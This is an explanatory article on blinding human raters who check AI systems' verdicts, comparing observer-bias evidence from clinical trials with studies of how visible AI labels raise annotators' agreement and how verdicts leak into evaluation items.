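# Blinding in human evaluation of AI outputs when the item shows the verdict being checked

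## What blinding means when people rate AI outputs

Blinding means keeping information from someone who has to make a judgement, so that the information cannot influence the judgement. Blinding has been an established principle in clinical trials since about 1950. People who evaluate AI systems face the same risk of influence whenever they ask someone to check a decision a system has already made.

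Take an invented example. A company uses a language model to test whether the quotations in its reports back up the claims beside them. (A model that scores or classifies the outputs of AI systems is called an LLM judge.) The company wants to know how often the model gets this right, so it shows a person, the rater, the following screen:

> Claim: The new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth.
>
> Quotation: "Average journey times on the route fell by 20% in August, while the schools were closed."
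>
> System's label: Supported
>
> Is the label correct? Yes / No

The item is everything on that screen, including the layout. The word "Supported" is the verdict under audit, which is the decision the rater has to check.

A rater who clicks "yes" may have weighed the quotation against the claim and found it good enough. She may have noticed the school holidays, thought the label a bit generous, and let it stand. Or she may have checked only that a fifth is 20%. The company receives the same click in every case. If it deleted the last two lines and asked instead whether the quotation supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, the rater who let the label stand might well answer "partly", because there would be no proposed label to accept.

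### Source, verdict and hypothesis

A study designer can hide an output's source, the verdict being checked, or the study's hypothesis from raters. Hiding one does not necessarily hide the others.

Source blinding means hiding which system or person produced the output. For the bus-lane item, the company would remove the model's name, any logo and the word "System's", so the rater could not tell whether a model or a colleague chose the label. Raters may score the same text differently if they think an AI wrote it, so source blinding matters a good deal when comparing systems with each other or with people. The rater would still see the word "Supported" on the screen.

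Verdict blinding means hiding the verdict under audit until the rater has answered. If the company removed the label but left a banner with the model's name, the rater would know the source but not the verdict. Removing the label doesn't hide the verdict if the company sends out only items that the model passed and the raters know this. A leak is anything in an item's features, wording or selection that reveals what the designer meant to hide. A designer cannot hide the verdict in every item. For example, a rater who has to say whether a model's explanation of its verdict is sound will see the verdict in the explanation.

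The hypothesis is what the people running the study expect or hope to find. An invitation that reads "please help us confirm that our checker is ready for launch" reveals the hypothesis to raters, even if nothing in the items does. Conversely, a rater can see both the label and the model's name without knowing whether the company hopes to keep the model or get rid of it.

"The raters were blinded" is a poor description of a study. A useful description names the people who were blinded and the information they lacked. Medical researchers have had the same problem with "double blind", which *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) calls ambiguous.

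### Endorsement and measurement

A rater's answer is a measurement when the rater gives it without seeing the verdict and an analyst compares the two afterwards. If the rater can see the verdict, the answer is an endorsement, which shows that the rater did not object.

When raters can see the model's label, the share they approve depends on how often they catch wrong labels as well as on how many labels are wrong. Suppose the company collects 100 answers with the label showing, and the raters approve 95 of the labels. If nobody objects to a correct label, it could be that five labels are wrong and the raters caught them all, that 10 are wrong and they caught half, or that 20 are wrong and they caught a quarter. The company therefore can't conclude from the approvals alone that the model is 95% accurate. It would also have to know how often its raters catch a wrong label, and one way to estimate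 that is to include planted errors, which are items whose displayed verdict is known to be wrong.

Blinded raters can also make mistakes, such as misreading a quotation. A careless rater who has not seen the model's label will often disagree with it, which makes the model look worse than it is, while one who has seen the label will mostly approve it, which makes the model look better. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the first error seems safer. However, verdict blinding does not prevent errors that the rater and the model share. If both miss the phrase "while the schools were closed", they will agree and both be wrong.

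When raters can see the label, their approvals are hard to interpret, but an objection is still fairly strong evidence of a problem, because the rater had to go against the answer on display.

### Kappa and the Wilson interval

Two statistics turn up constantly in reports of such checks.

Kappa is the agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 items, and each calls 90 of them supported. They both say "supported" on 82 items and both say "not supported" on 2, so they agree on 84%. That sounds respectable. But two people who each said "supported" 90% of the time, without reading anything, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

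(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

So the raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict. If each had called half of the items supported, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement does not account for a shared cue. Two raters who both follow the label on the screen will agree on hard items as well as easy ones, so kappa will be high. A high kappa among raters who saw the verdict is therefore weak evidence that any of them judged independently.

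The Wilson interval is a confidence interval for a proportion, meaning a range of values for the true proportion that fits the sample reasonably well. Its merit is that it remains usable with few items or with results of 0% or 100%. For an observed proportion p in n items, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a rater approves 20 labels out of 20. The usual textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 items are too few to rule out a lower approval rate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 20 / (20 + 3.84), or 84%, to 100%. With 200 approvals out of 200, its lower end rises to 98%.

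The interval accounts only for random variation in which items were sampled. If the rater saw the model's labels, the interval estimates how often that rater would approve such labels, and the share of correct labels could lie well outside it. Collecting more of these ratings narrows the interval but doesn't move it closer to the model's accuracy.

### Why medicine blinds the people who assess outcomes

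In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care. An outcome assessor later judges how each patient has done, for example whether an ulcer has healed or angina has become less severe. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't prevent bias in these later judgements. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment, and hopes that it works, may call a nearly closed wound "healed" in a patient who received it and "not healed" in one who didn't. This is called observer bias or detection bias.

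The usual remedy is to prevent such bias because, according to the overview *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique can reliably correct for it once it has entered a trial. Blinded assessment is now common in at least some fields. Of the 52 trials covered in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, 44 reported blinded assessors. All 18 trials that relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician did so, although five of them did not state how they kept the assessors blind.

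The most direct test of whether blinding matters is to have a blinded and a non-blinded assessor judge the same outcome in the same trial. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) searched for trials that had done this with a yes/no outcome and found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes involved personal judgement, such as the healing of wounds or the severity of angina, and 15 of the trials concerned surgery or another procedure. The review itself also used blinding. The colleagues who scored the trials for possible confounders worked from copies with the results of the comparison blanked out.

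Their measure was the ratio of odds ratios, which is the non-blinded assessor's odds ratio divided by the blinded assessor's. In an invented trial with 100 patients in each group, the blinded assessor counts 30 treatment failures in the treated group and 50 in the comparison group. The odds of failure are 30/70 and 50/50, so the odds ratio is 0.43. A lower odds ratio makes the treatment look better. The non-blinded assessor counts 22 failures and 50, which gives an odds ratio of 0.28. The ratio of odds ratios is then 0.66, and any value below 1 means that the treatment looked more effective to the non-blinded assessor.

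Across the 21 trials, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The ratios in single trials varied widely, from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six trials the non-blinded assessors were not more optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rightly advise against using the 36% as a correction factor, since nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a given trial.

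Non-blinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, but the gap was 35% in the treated groups and 18% in the comparison groups. In the 12 trials with the relevant data, median agreement between the two kinds of assessor was 78%. Changing the classification of a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias completely. (In the invented trial above, the two assessors' counts differ by eight patients out of 200.) A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that a visible verdict did no harm, because a few errors in the same direction can shift a result more than many errors that cancel out.

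One might expect more bias where the outcome calls for more judgement. The pooled ratios were consistent with this, at 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. The article counts 17 clearly subjective trials in its text but 16 in a table.

Reviews of the same design for other kinds of outcome found bias in the same direction. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that non-blinded assessors exaggerated effects on measurement scales by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). For outcomes that measure the time until an event, the corresponding ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

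### The comparisons that found no difference

Moustgaard and colleagues reached a different result in their 2020 study, MetaBLIND. They started from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of the same question, with 1,153 trials in all. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the trials that used blinding with those that did not, then averaged the differences. For outcome assessors judging subjective outcomes, they had 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, about half of them with blinded assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.86 to 1.18, so on average there was no sign of exaggeration. As the outcomes became more subjective, the ratio rose from 0.94 to 1.05 to 1.10. Observer bias would have made it fall, but each of these estimates is too imprecise to carry much weight.

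Page and colleagues pooled four earlier studies of this type and also found a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) across objective and subjective outcomes combined. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which looked at side effects in 858 trials, found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07).

The two sets of results answer different questions. When two assessors judge the same patients, the treatment and the running of the trial are also held constant, but when researchers compare one trial with another, all of these can vary along with the blinding. Trials with blinded assessors in MetaBLIND were also more likely to have hidden the assignment sequence properly and to have complete data. Confounding of that sort should make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, so it does not explain a null result. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that a different kind might,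 because trials run under loose, everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller treatment effects. The smaller effects would then offset the exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

The MetaBLIND team could also have misclassified some trials, because they mostly had to infer from published reports who had been blinded. They counted everyone in a "double blind" placebo trial as blinded unless the report stated otherwise. Random misclassification pulls the ratio towards 1, as does blinding that failed partway through a trial. Selection may also matter, because a meta-analysis can contribute only if it mixes blinded and non-blinded trials, and meta-analysts may have been more willing to mix them when their results were similar.

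Comparisons between trials can still detect some differences. In an analysis that left out studies with no events, the study of side effects found ratios of 0.64 for trials that did not blind patients and 0.68 for trials that did not blind care providers. It detected no difference for trials that did not blind assessors.

Comparisons within trials also have problems. Few trials use both a blinded and a non-blinded assessor, and the researchers who chose this design may have had a particular reason to worry about bias. None of the 21 trials was free of all five confounders that Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for. For example, in a trial of a filler for facial folds, the non-blinded clinician inspected the patient in person, while the blinded evaluators worked from photographs. Differences like this may explain some of the gap between blinded and non-blinded assessments.

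Comparisons within trials seem the better guide to whether knowledge changes a judgement, because they come closest to varying only that knowledge. The review *The impact of blinding on trial results* grades the evidence similarly, with moderate certainty for the within-trial finding on yes/no outcomes and low certainty for the comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that a lack of blinding causes large bias everywhere, but they accept that it causes considerable bias in some settings, say it is unclear what distinguishes those settings, and recommend that trials keep blinding where they can.

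The size of the effect does not carry over to AI evaluation in any case, because a non-blinded assessor in a trial knows which treatment the patient received and may expect a certain outcome, while the rater of the bus-lane item sees the outcome already filled in. A closer parallel in medicine is the committees that review assessments made by non-blinded clinicians. Their members do not know which treatment the patient received, but they often know what the clinician concluded, and in some trials they review only the cases that the clinician reported as events. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with such committees for these reasons, so the 36% does not cover people who check a verdict they can see.

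## Deciding whether an item can be blinded

A designer can hide a verdict from a rater if the rater can answer the question without seeing it. An item that asks "Is the label correct?" has to show the label, but the designer may be able to blind the item by changing the question. Raters can answer "Does the quotation support the claim?" without seeing the label, and their answers can still show whether the label was right.

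### The removal test

A designer can check each type of item in a few minutes:

1. Write down the verdict under audit in one sentence. For the bus-lane item, it is "The model decided that the quotation supports the claim." If the sentence joins two decisions with "and", test each decision separately.
2. Delete everything that reveals the verdict, such as labels, ticks, colours and telling file names.
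3. Try to answer the question using what is left. If that works, the disclosure was accidental and the deleted parts can stay out.
4. If it doesn't work, look for a different question that would test the same verdict. If there is one, the disclosure was still accidental.
5. If there is no such question, the disclosure is necessary and the answers will be endorsements.

A new question tests the same verdict only if the designer can state beforehand which answers would agree with it. Suppose the model can choose only "Supported" or "Not supported", while the rater can choose "fully", "partly" or "not at all". The designer can defensibly count "partly" as agreeing with "Supported" or as disagreeing, but should decide before reading the answers, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick whichever makes the model look better.

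The test applies to each question separately, because one study can contain questions of both kinds. For instance, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a physician author validate 70 items from six stages of their work on AI-written clinical notes. They describe three of those stages as structurally blinded.

### The claim and the verdict on it

To check whether a quotation supports a claim, a rater has to read the claim, but she doesn't need to know that the system accepted it.

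The claim and the verdict are easy to confuse because both are assertions, often written by the same model. Reading the claim first may affect how the rater reads the quotation. If the claim says "a fifth", for example, she will be looking for that figure and will be pleased to find "20%". But reading the claim first is part of the task, and anyone who reads the company's report will do the same.

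What counts as the verdict depends on what the audit is for. Suppose the model had written the claim as a summary of the quotation, and the company wanted to know whether the summary was accurate. The claim would then be the verdict under audit, so a blinded rater should not see it. She could read the quotation alone and answer "By how much did journey times fall, and over what period?" An analyst would then compare her answer with the model's summary. This would probably make the missing school holidays easier to notice.

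### Four types of item

The table applies the removal test to four common items.

| Item | Question that reveals the verdict | Question that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with quotation | Is the label "Supported" correct? | Does the quotation support the claim fully, partly or not at all? |
| Rejection with reasons | Was the system right to reject this claim? | Does the quotation support the claim fully, partly or not at all? |
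| Flag with repair | Did the system correct a real error? | Does the quotation support this sentence? (asked about each version separately) |
| Judge's written rationale | Is this explanation sound? | None that still rates the explanation |

When an item is a claim with a quotation, a rejection with reasons or a flag with a repair, raters cannot answer the questions in the middle column blind, because they have to see the claim, the reasons or the repair to judge it. They can still test most of the verdicts blind by answering the questions in the right-hand column.

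A claim with a quotation is the easiest item to blind, as the bus-lane example showed. The only serious objection is that the claim's presence in the sample may reveal that the system accepted it, but that problem comes from how the company chose the items.

**Rejection with reasons.** Suppose the claim is "The bus lane has paid for itself" and the quotation is "Fares on the route brought in £2 million last year." The system has written, "Rejected. The quotation gives revenue but no costs." This contains two verdicts, the rejection and the reason for it. A rater can test whether the quotation fails to support the claim from the claim and quotation alone. She answers the same question as she would for an accepted claim, so the company can put accepted and rejected claims in one queue.

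The other verdict is that the quotation gives no costs. The rater could test this by answering "Does the quotation state what the bus lane cost?" That question is rather pointed, and a rater who sees it only on rejected claims will soon learn that it signals a rejection. The company should ask it about some accepted claims too.

Checking the reasons separately is useful because a system can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a test in which a model auditor examined 25 research results with errors planted consistently in the log, the results file and the report. The auditor flagged 23 of them, but two of those flags rested on wrong calculations. A check of the flags alone would have given it full credit for both. Models made all the ratings in that study, including the judgment that these two calculations were wrong.

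**Flag with repair.** Suppose the system flags the bus-lane claim and replaces it with "Journey times fell by a fifth in August, while the schools were closed." This involves two decisions, that the original was faulty and that the replacement is sound. The company can pair each sentence with the quotation and show the two items to different raters. If they answer "partly" for the original and "fully" for the replacement, the ratings support both decisions. If they answer "fully" for both, the replacement is sound, but the original did not need repair.

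Showing the two versions side by side in random order would take less time, but the rater would know that someone had found fault with one of them. She could probably guess that the longer, more careful sentence was the corrected one, and if the changes were tracked, she would know for certain.

Flags for missing information are harder to blind. If a system reports that a clinical note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, the rater can't judge the report without learning about the allergy. Asking "Is anything missing from this note?" hides the flag, but a rater might list three other omissions and overlook the allergy, leaving it unclear whether she disagreed with the system or just hadn't noticed. A list of facts to check would work better. Fox and colleagues used this method to help LLM judges find omissions. They listed the facts established in the consultation, then checked each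 one against the note. A human rater could get a similar list that mixes the allergy with facts the system considers present, and mark whether the note records each fact before she sees the system's verdict.

The list made a considerable difference for LLM judges. Eight designs without it scored 0.50 to 0.63 at telling a note with an omission from an intact copy, where 0.50 is chance. For notes with added or altered content, they scored 0.79 to 0.94. Even with fact-by-fact checking, the more sensitive of two methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. People may need the list less, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. For a human rater, then, the list's main advantage is that it gets an answer about the flagged fact without singling that fact out.

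**Judge's written rationale.** Suppose an LLM judge has written "Supported. The quotation reports a 20% fall, which equals the fifth in the claim", and the company wants to know whether this is a good explanation. Deleting the word "Supported" would not blind the rater, because the reasons make the verdict obvious. The designer could edit the reasons so that they favour neither verdict, but the rater would then be rating the designer's text instead of the judge's.

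Here the rater has to see the verdict, but this disclosure covers less than it may seem to. Other raters can test the verdict itself by judging the claim and quotation without the rationale. A blinded rater can also check individual statements in the rationale, such as whether the quotation reports a 20% fall. The designer can still hide which model wrote the text, what other raters thought of it and whether anyone later overturned the verdict.

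A rater has to see the conclusion to judge whether it follows from the reasons, or whether the reasons leave out something important, such as the school holidays in this example. A rater who already agrees with "Supported" may be less inclined to look for such a gap, and hiding text will not correct that.

### When the choice of items reveals the verdict

A company may have a sensible reason to check only the claims its model accepted, since those are the ones that appear in its reports. But a rater who knows this also knows that the model marked every item "Supported", even if the label is hidden.

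The rater may also work it out for herself. After 40 reasonable claims in a row, she will probably expect the next to be reasonable, even if nobody has told her how the company chose them.

Mixing in rejected claims removes this cue, but the proportion matters. If 95 of 100 claims are accepted ones and the rater knows the proportion, she can guess "accepted" every time and get 95% of the verdicts right without reading the claims. With 50 accepted and 50 rejected claims, she would get only half right this way. The company would also find out about claims the model wrongly rejected, which don't appear in a sample of accepted claims.

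A sample split evenly between acceptances and rejections does not resemble the model's normal output, so the analyst has to weight the results by how often the model gives each verdict. Suppose the model accepted 900 claims and rejected 100, and the company samples 100 of each. Blinded raters agree with 92 of the acceptances and 70 of the rejections. Agreement in the sample is 81%, but the estimate for all 1,000 claims is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 90%.

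The mixture works only if accepted and rejected claims look alike apart from their content. A rater can soon tell them apart if an editor has corrected typing errors only in the accepted claims, or if the rejected claims have a different layout or all sit at the end of the queue. The designer should take both kinds of claim from the same stage of the process and shuffle them.

A rater may still read a weak quotation and think that the model must have rejected it. Blinding does not need to prevent this, because she is guessing the verdict from her own judgement of the evidence, whereas a leak lets her learn the verdict before she judges.

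Another option is to select items on which two systems disagree. Fox and colleagues had a blinded physician examine the ten notes on which their fact-checking method and the best single-prompt judge reached opposite conclusions. The physician sided with the fact-checking method on all ten. A rater who knows how the items were selected knows that the systems disagreed, but not which system reached which conclusion. This protection fails if the rater also knows that one system does nearly all the flagging. The sample also provides little evidence about cases where both systems are wrong in the same way.

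### Leaks in three studies with model reviewers

A designer who removes the verdict from an item can still leave it somewhere else. Three recent papers describe such leaks in detail. All three used language models as reviewers, so the papers are better evidence of how information leaks than of how strongly people would react to it.

**An expected score in the instructions.** In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to describe short animations of moving triangles, some of which show one triangle coaxing or deceiving another. Three LLM judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how far it attributed intentions to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the scene. The researchers compared these scores with the average scores of human groups in an earlier study.

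For each clip, the judges' instructions gave the type of animation, a one-sentence script and an expected range such as "Expected Intent: 4-5". The range came from the human average the researchers planned to use for comparison. Zhang and colleagues recognised in an audit of their own prompt that this made the comparison partly circular.

The researchers removed only the expected range and ran the scoring again with the same descriptions, judges and scoring rules. For the clips about intentions, the mean intention score fell from 2.33 to 2.25 in one version of the task and from 2.46 to 2.31 in the other. The nearest human group stayed the same for every type of clip. The leak had therefore raised these scores slightly, which worked against the paper's main finding that the models attribute too little intention.

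The researchers kept the type of animation and the script in the instructions. The human raters in the earlier study had also known the script, because they needed it to decide whether a description fitted the scene. Under the removal test, the disclosure is therefore necessary for that score. A judge probably doesn't need the script to decide how much intention a description attributes, since the description alone should be enough. The best argument for showing it there is that it keeps the scores comparable with the earlier human ones. Zhang and colleagues sensibly describe what they hid from whom instead of calling their procedure "double-blind".

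**A file list that includes the answer**

The second leak comes from Dong's own quality control. A model from a different vendor reviewed every report in the project, and each review prompt included the claimed result. To find out how this affected the reviews, the AI agent that ran the studies under Dong's direction resubmitted a report that had already passed. The agent left all figures and earlier verdicts out of the new prompt and asked the reviewer to calculate the result independently first.

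However, the prompt also listed the files relevant to the review, and two of them, including the project's record of the claim under review, contained the figures. Dong accepts that "the blinding was not enforced" and that the reviewer's agreement with the earlier result therefore establishes nothing.

The reviewer also reported six substantive problems that six earlier rounds had missed. Dong does not present this as a success for blinding, because it was a single uncontrolled comparison and a seventh ordinary round might also have found new problems. In later reviews, the prompt omitted the conclusions but the report stayed on the file list, with an instruction to derive the result before reading it. Dong does not count this as blinding, because it relies on the reviewer's compliance, which someone who reads only the final review can't check.

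**Reasoning text that gives away its origin.** In *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes more useful reasoning about a search query when it can also see possible results. Across four conditions, the model saw the query alone, with a correct result, with a correct and an incorrect result labelled as such, or with the same two results unlabelled.

A second model then compared reasoning from each of these three conditions with reasoning from the query-only condition, for 1,000 queries. The researchers randomised which text appeared on the left and masked the names of the conditions. They could not mask the text itself, and they acknowledged in their instructions to the judge that the prose could sometimes reveal the condition. A phrase like "the second of these documents fits better" could hardly come from a model that had seen no documents.

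The judge flagged text that mentioned such a comparison or contained details found only in the results. It flagged 79.6% of the texts written with two unlabelled results, against 27.4% with one correct result and 23.6% with two labelled results. Clues to the condition were therefore common, especially in texts written with two unlabelled results. The percentages do not measure how often the judge worked out the condition, since nobody asked it to guess.

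That condition also received the best ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average advantage over the query-only text was 0.772, against 0.451 for the condition with one correct result. Among queries for which the judge flagged no text in any condition, the advantages were 0.395 and 0.275, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from 0.32 to 0.12. The judge may have favoured texts whose origin it recognised, but it is also possible that details from the results made the reasoning more useful, or that the unflagged queries were already different. Yang and colleagues treat the breakdown as descriptive, which seems right. They also say that the audit was not fully independent blinding, because they expanded it after earlier results had been unblinded.

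### What carries over to human raters

The routes carry over because they depend on what the rater can see. A person can find the results in a shared folder, read an expected score in a briefing sheet or recognise a telltale phrase in a rationale. Removing the results file from the folder solves the first problem, whereas asking raters not to open it leaves the company in the same position as Dong.

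The effect may be larger or smaller in people. People skim long instructions and may never notice an expected score on page four. But the judges in the triangle study scored each clip in a separate call, while a person remembers earlier items and may discuss them with colleagues. Clues that accumulate, such as a long run of accepted claims, are therefore likely to matter more for people.

A leak is also harder to measure with human raters. Zhang and colleagues could delete one block of text and have the same judges rescore the same descriptions with no memory of their first scores. People who repeat the task will remember some of their answers, so the company would have to randomly assign raters to versions with and without the leak, and would need enough raters to detect a difference of perhaps a tenth of a point.

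## How much a visible verdict changes the rating

People agree with a machine's answer more often when they can see it. In studies that compare ratings with and without the answer in view, agreement rises by anywhere from a slight amount to more than 40 percentage points. The studies differ in their tasks, raters and measures of agreement, so a company can't use any of these figures to predict how much its own raters' agreement would rise.

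Survey organisations faced this problem before LLM judges existed. After one person sorts survey answers into categories, a second person can check the work with the first person's codes in view (dependent verification) or without them (independent verification). Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that checkers who saw the first codes missed at least 50% of the errors. In a related experiment, people who checked a list of homes added only 81% of the missing ones. Hiding the first answer helps checkers find more errors, but Lyberg and colleagues note that it costs more, is harder to administer and doesn't produce error-free checks either.

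### Agreement with the answer hidden and in view

The closest match to the bus-lane check comes from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation tested systems that look up documents and cite them in their answers. Human judges decided whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared their labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Judges who worked from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Judges who saw GPT-4o's label and could change it matched it for 72% of 4,165 pairs.

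However, the two conditions used different topics, 22 judged from scratch and 14 with the labels in view. (A topic is a search query, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, with the competing systems' answers to it.) If the 14 topics had clearer passages, agreement on them would have been higher even with the labels hidden. GPT-4o did label the two sets similarly, choosing "full support" for 46% of pairs in the first and 49% in the second, and "no support" for 18% and 19%. Chance agreement doesn't explain the gap either, since the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with the labels in view. The visible labels probably account for a good part of the 16-point difference, but these data aren't enough to tell how much.

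Most of the difference came from pairs where GPT-4o or the judge chose "partial support". GPT-4o chose "full support" and the judge chose "no support" in about the same share of pairs in both conditions (5.9% and 6.3%). Apparently, the judges still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was plainly wrong, but accepted its label more readily in borderline cases.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) avoided the problem of different topics by using the same texts in every condition. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community discussions about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family or mistrust of vaccines. Some saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's choices listed below the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw those choices already highlighted in the answer form. Each worker took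 part in only one condition. Five workers judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The published abstract, which includes a partial replication on a second set of conversations, gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Another version gives 410 annotators.

Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it included 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the themes in advance. A researcher who took unanimity as a sign of careful work would therefore have trusted the assisted answers more.

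The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human answers, as a company might. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unassisted workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both calculations, so the scores rose only because the human answers had changed.

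The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about the discussions. Unassisted workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's choices as text found it in 19.

These effects are large, but the task was hard for crowdworkers. Agreement between them was low to medium in a preliminary test, and many of the excerpts have no single right answer. Schroeder and colleagues accept that specialists might follow the suggestions less. They add that new workers may have learned from the suggestions how to apply the themes, which would make some of the assisted answers better than the unassisted ones.

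A smaller study found a similar shift among people who were closer to specialists. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to assign 13 topics to sections of school improvement plans. Each analyst handled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with the suggestions and a warning that these might bias them. Agreement with the model was 55% when they worked alone, 73% with suggestions, and 71% with suggestions and a warning. Kappa between analysts was 0.57 when they worked alone, 0.71 with suggestions, and 0.69 with suggestions and a warning. All the analysts went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the differences, and the figures are imprecise with only six people.

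### Studies that found little change

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found a much weaker effect. Two annotators checked 24 labels for emotion and tone on 40 Polish texts while seeing the answers of a language model, DeepSeek-V3. Agreement between the annotators, and between each of them and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the annotators then chose the labels themselves without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore showed the model's answers again for another 160 texts.

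Langner and colleagues' decision would be sensible if a larger study found the same, because few organisations would pay 50% more for nearly identical answers. But their study used only two annotators and does not report the size of the fall. The blind phase also came after the annotators had reviewed 960 of the model's labels (24 for each of 40 texts) and might have learned its labelling patterns. Langner and colleagues were also trying to estimate how reliable the labels were, so the influence of the displayed labels matters more than if they had only wanted to correct the data.

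Still, a visible answer probably makes little difference on some tasks. If raters would choose the same label anyway, showing it to them can't raise agreement much. The results by theme in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment fit this. Unassisted workers came closest to GPT-4 on discussions of life after the pandemic, with an F1 of 0.81, and this was the only theme for which GPT-4's suggestions did not raise the score.

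Akter and colleagues also report that how often analysts assigned each topic did not differ significantly between conditions, which they take as a sign that the findings remained stable. This is compatible with the rise in agreement, because an analyst can drop a topic from one section and add it to another without changing its frequency. The test was also weak, since for several topics a change of ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant. Someone auditing individual verdicts should give more weight to the agreement figures.

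The saving in time is uncertain too. Schroeder and colleagues' workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Akter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in working time with and without suggestions. Raters who see a verdict have to read and consider it, which can use up whatever time they save by not starting from scratch.

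### When the displayed verdict is wrong

A rise in agreement is harmless if the verdicts are right. Researchers have deliberately given people bad advice to find out what happens when the verdicts are wrong.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had participants classify images of invented tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. The task was easy and had a clear answer. A simulated AI gave advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In their third experiment, one group received no advice and served as a baseline. Participants who received advice made more errors than this group, and a warning about AI errors protected them only partly.

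In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants kept repeating the AI's systematic errors after it stopped advising them. Raters who move from visible to hidden verdicts may therefore keep making the system's errors, which is another reason to be cautious about Langner and colleagues' blind phase.

Vicente and Matute are more positive about warnings than Akter and colleagues. In an experiment with 175 students, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The first wording did more to reduce participants' tendency to follow wrong advice, even though the two statements are equivalent. The two papers' results don't necessarily conflict, because Akter and colleagues measured agreement with all the suggestions. If most suggestions are good, a warning that makes analysts reject a few bad ones will hardly lower total agreement.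 A specific warning seems worth adding when a rater has to see the verdict, but the evidence doesn't support using a warning instead of hiding the verdict.

Showing the verdict later seems to help more directly. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to read witness statements and judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty. Participants saw a fictitious AI system's assessment either before or after making their own. In the first of two experiments, 150 people without legal training judged three cases each, and the AI was wrong only about the last. Across the experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when the assessment came first. The statements in each case all pointed the same way, most of them clearly, so a wrong assessment should have been fairly easy to spot. It would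 be harder to spot in a real audit, where the evidence is often mixed.

Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than those who saw it first or not at all. In the other, people were choosing healthier meals. When the AI's advice was wrong, they did better if they had answered before seeing it, though they still followed some of it.

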